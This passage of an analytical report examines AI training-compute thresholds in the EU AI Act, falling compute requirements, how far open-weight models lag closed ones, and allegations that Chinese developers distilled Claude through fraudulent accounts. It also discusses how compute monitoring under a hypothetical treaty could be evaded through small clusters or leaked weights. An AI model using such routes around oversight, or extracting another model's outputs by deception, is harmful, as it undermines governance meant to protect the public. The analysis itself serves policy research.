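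Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission would have to lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability, but raise it as leading companies use more compute if it wants to cover only the most advanced models. If compute requirements fall threefold a year and the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, then after two years the threshold would need to be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the first purpose and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the second, about 150 times higher.

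The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the second aim, which is that the threshold should continue "to single out the most advanced models". Raising the threshold would serve that aim but let older dangerous capabilities spread in models below it. A copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026.

### Distillation, modification and longer reasoning

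Distillation weakens the threshold because a student model can take far less compute to train than its teacher did. The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune (further train) an existing model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant of a large general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose.

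Training the teacher model often takes by far the largest share of the total compute. A company that shrinks its own model knows how much that was, but one that trains on the answers of a rival's closed model usually doesn't, so it can't report the full total.

Another gap concerns developers who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. This rule spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork, and the original provider keeps its own duties. But a developer could add a great deal of capability without reaching the limit, since good post-training can take little compute.

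The threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more compute to produce their answers. Under a simple hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson, doubling inference compute can make up for halving training compute. A model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, could then match one at the threshold by using four times as much compute per answer. This substitution has limits, and it makes every answer more expensive, so it is more useful for a few valuable or dangerous tasks than for a product with millions of users.

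### When monitoring might stop working

A compute threshold that triggers extra paperwork can be somewhat out of date and still be useful, but a ban on dangerous training runs has less room for error. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) considers an international agreement under which states would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict some research.

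Falling compute requirements would weaken such an agreement. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold above which they monitor data centres, and developers could eventually train dangerous models on groups of chips too small to monitor. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if requirements kept falling, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

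The date when a single card could produce a given capability is uncertain because it depends on how fast compute requirements fall. A card that completes 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would come within reach of a year-long run in roughly 2 years if requirements fell 60-fold a year, 7 years if they fell threefold a year, and almost 13 years if they halved every 13 months. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4 years longer. The card might also have too little memory. But monitoring would become very difficult long before one card was enough, because governments can't easily watch every cluster of a hundred chips.

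New ways to spread training over distant clusters would make the problem worse. Better methods are also almost impossible to take back once people know them, so Barnett wants governments to act early, and to restrict research if they intend to hold back AI for more than a few months. He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. His warning is sound if compute requirements for small runs keep falling quickly, but scale-dependent gains would help small runs least. Restricting research would also have a downside, because the same methods make harmless models cheaper.

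He puts more weight on preventing the first dangerous model than on containing it afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. No government could verify that a rival had deleted every copy. A capability can therefore escape control through a leak as well as through falling training requirements, and a leak could be much faster.

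### Do small developers catch up?

In the table of three developers, the lead stays the same because all budgets are constant. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what happens when the leader's budget keeps growing. Both developers start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP. One never spends more on a run, while the other raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold for both. With C as effective compute, each model's loss is

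L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

The leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both models' losses approach the limit of 1.7. By then the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a run, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, so the last part of the curve can't happen as described. However, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

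The real-world evidence is mixed. The best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens got closer to the best model at any price. But for open models of a fixed size, which are a better stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap to the best model seemed to stay constant or grow.

A gap in loss may shrink without the gap shrinking on the measures people care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap always disappears in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, but usually persists or grows if it has none. For instance, if capability is proportional to the logarithm of compute, a leader whose compute grows faster pulls further ahead every year.

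The same models can produce both results. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that it doubles every seven months at the frontier and that the two developers start level when GPT-4 comes out. Their formulas give these figures:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Small developer's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Small developer's success |
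|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

Someone who needs help with one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference after ten years, while someone who wants to hand over a year-long project would have only one choice. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts. A shorter doubling time would bring the dates forward without changing the pattern.

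Small developers eventually reach a dangerous capability that has a fixed threshold, just as they eventually reach the one-hour task. In this model, they make about 0.55 years of progress for each year of progress at the frontier, so if the leader reaches the capability after five years, a small developer reaches it after about nine. The leader's advantage could last where there is no fixed threshold, as with the number of targets an attacker can hit or the ability to outwit a defender who also uses AI.

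The model assumes that better methods and chips reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep methods and data to themselves, which would fit the large differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues estimated. They point out that small developers still catch up on any measure with an upper limit, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, but this may take too long to matter much for policy. If only half of algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, reached small developers, they would need about 15 years instead of nine to reach the capability in the example. With better chips alone, they would need almost 40 years.

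Scale-dependent gains would also make small developers take longer to catch up. Fogelson and colleagues treat such gains as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending, which delays catching up but does not prevent it. Complete secrecy is unlikely, since methods also spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. For the next decade, how quickly methods spread matters more than whether small developers eventually catch up.

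## Comparing open and closed models

Open-weight models also spread capabilities, because people can download them instead of training their own. Analysts usually describe how far these models trail closed ones by the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. This lag is useful for planning. In cybersecurity, for instance, it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can use a capability without the developer's safeguards. Some people also use the lag to compare methods, but that requires information that closed developers rarely publish.

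### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its analysts took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

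The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "significantly better". The analysts recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four. That two-month difference is twice the apparent increase since the earlier period.

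Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scores 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out, so without one it would have reached at least six months by 28 May.

The analysts also measured the gap in points. It averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This is closer to the six months from the stricter rule than to the headline figure of four months.

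An open model can also be only a few months behind one closed model and still score well below the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models available in June 2026 using the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

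Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models.

### Cyber tests and projections

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

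AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The gap in cyber capability therefore seemed to be narrowing, while the general capability gap measured by Epoch AI grew slightly. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jumps two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that this caution was justified. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. In October, an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

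Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* appears to cover the same analysis, but describes the result as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That term is too broad, because the index covers only cyber capabilities. Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, but neither result replaces its four-month average for general capability.

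Tom's Hardware also suggests that the general lag could grow to nine months. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and adds the expected effects of tighter chip controls and defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he also expects the gap to widen in the near term. These are projections, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag.

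### From months to effective compute

A lag can be converted into effective compute by assuming how fast the frontier moves. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of g, a lag of m months equals a factor of

(c × g)^(m/12)

With c at 5, the different measures of Epoch AI's gap give these results:

| Measure of the gap | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
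|---|---|---|
| Headline lag, 4 months | 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Stricter rule, 6 months | 3.9-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 8 points at 14 points a year | 4.7-fold | 9.4-fold |

Faster efficiency growth makes the same four months equal to more effective compute because the frontier moves further in that time. It doesn't imply that closed developers have better methods. Many combinations of training compute and efficiency fit the same gap:

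| Closed developer's training compute, relative to the open developer's | Efficiency if the gap is 2.5-fold | Efficiency if the gap is 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Closed 2.5 times better | Closed 3.7 times better |
| 2.5 times as much | Equal | Closed 1.5 times better |
| 10 times as much | Open 4 times better | Open 2.7 times better |

The answer therefore depends on training compute, which most closed developers don't disclose. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though Epoch labels that compute estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model released less than six months later, scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 times less. The time between the two releases would explain only a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grew threefold a year, and only a factor of 3 if it grew tenfold a year.

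Moonshot therefore seems to have a large efficiency advantage, but its size depends on which model is used for comparison. Grok 4, another closed model, scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for both closed models are speculative, and neither comparison accounts for training on other models' outputs or for differences in post-training.

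OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5. The open model scores 9 points lower and was trained with an estimated thirteenth of the compute. OpenAI presumably had the same methods available for both models, so the gap more likely reflects what it chose to build and release than a difference in methods.

### Release dates, tests and budgets

Developers decide when to release a model, and a delay changes the measured lag between closed and open models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds almost four months to any open model's lag behind o3. Open models can be delayed too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Its lag is shorter if it ends at the announcement than if it ends when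 anyone can download the model.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of open and closed models. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires models to turn flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 at least six months behind closed models.

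GLM-5.3 also shows why efficiency comparisons should count post-training compute as well as pretraining compute. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If only pretraining were counted, the improvement would appear to have required no extra compute. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai's skill, built over long experience, is the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading public US models. That is plausible, but without figures for post-training compute, outsiders can't separate the effect of skill from that of additional compute.

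Inference budgets cause a similar problem. AISI compared models under the same token limits, but their tokens cost very different amounts. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Comparing models at equal cost, which is not the same as equal compute, would therefore favour the open ones, at least on tasks where the user can recognise a successful attempt.

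Many of the leading open models also come from Chinese developers with restricted access to chips. A developer with less compute may trail even with better methods, and the shortage gives it a strong reason to improve them. Comparing open and closed models therefore partly compares Chinese and US supplies of computing power. Chan told VOA that the real benchmark for Chinese developers will be models they train entirely on domestic chips. Comparing the efficiency of those models would still require knowing how much compute they used.

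### The distillation accusations

An open developer can match a closed model sooner by training on its answers (distillation), even without a better way to develop the capability from scratch. US companies say this has happened on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique that developers routinely use on their own models.

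Anthropic made much larger claims on 10 September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives its figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives the one for Moonshot:

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
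|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July |

Anthropic said Alibaba's accounts all used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending their customers' questions to Claude, presenting the answers as their own, and using them for training. According to VOA, OpenAI said it had stopped a similar effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning and had traced some of the activity to people with ties to Moonshot.

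Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had earlier denied that K3's gains came from distillation. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for US claims about K3. Their criticism predates Anthropic's September figures and so doesn't address them.

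Anthropic's account records are relevant evidence, but outsiders can't check them, and the company competes with the developers it accuses. The FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies two days before Anthropic's report. Those accusations add some support to Anthropic's claims, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from US companies.

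Even if the figures are correct, they don't show how much the Chinese models improved. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, about 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. That is far too little to replace pretraining but could be very valuable in post-training. Moonshot also released K3 in July, so some of the exchanges may have come too late to affect it.

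Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, quotes Anthropic's earlier claim that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Testing this claim would require training the same model with and without the disputed data.

If Moonshot sometimes answered questions with Claude, as alleged, a tester who used Moonshot's own service might have measured Claude's performance by mistake. Testers can avoid this by running the downloaded model on independent hardware.

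### Why efficiency studies use open models

Researchers often estimate efficiency from open models because their compute figures are the most reliable. Anyone can count a downloaded model's parameters, and many developers publish the number of training tokens. In Epoch AI's data, several leading open models from 2025 have compute estimates between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while most of the leading closed models from that year have no estimate.

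Applying an efficiency growth rate from open models to closed ones is valid only if both groups improve at the same speed. This can be true even if closed developers are always twice as efficient, since a constant lead doesn't change the yearly rate. But if their efficiency grew fourfold a year while that of open developers grew threefold, their advantage would increase by a factor of 2.4 in three years, and data from open models alone wouldn't show it.

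Estimates of efficiency gains based on open models could be too low or too high. Closed developers may keep their best methods secret, which would make open models improve more slowly. Open developers can also learn from closed models' outputs, which would make the measured efficiency of open models rise faster than their developers' ability to create new capabilities on their own.

The comparison also depends on how developers divide compute between training and running their models. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models train on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla formula recommends, which takes more training compute but makes them cheaper to run. If closed developers have done this to a different extent, the difference in training compute between open and closed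 models with the same score partly reflects how each group expects people to use its models.

### What developers would need to disclose

A fair comparison requires knowing how much compute went into pretraining, post-training, generating synthetic data and training any teacher models. Developers would also have to disclose which training data came from other companies' models, even if they don't know how much compute those models took. Knowing when training finished would help separate technical progress from release delays.

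Testers would then need to run the models on private tasks with several inference budgets, measured in both FLOP and tokens, because a single budget can favour a model that answers with little compute or one that benefits from long reasoning.

These disclosures would let readers compare two finished models, but readers still couldn't tell whether one developer's advantage grows with compute. For that, each developer would have to train models of several sizes with a single recipe and report their losses on the same unseen text. Measuring loss per character would keep tokenizer differences from distorting the result.

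Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret for their current models. Figures for models two or three years old would be less sensitive and would still help researchers estimate past efficiency growth. For newer models, an independent auditor could examine confidential records and publish only the compute ratio and its uncertainty.
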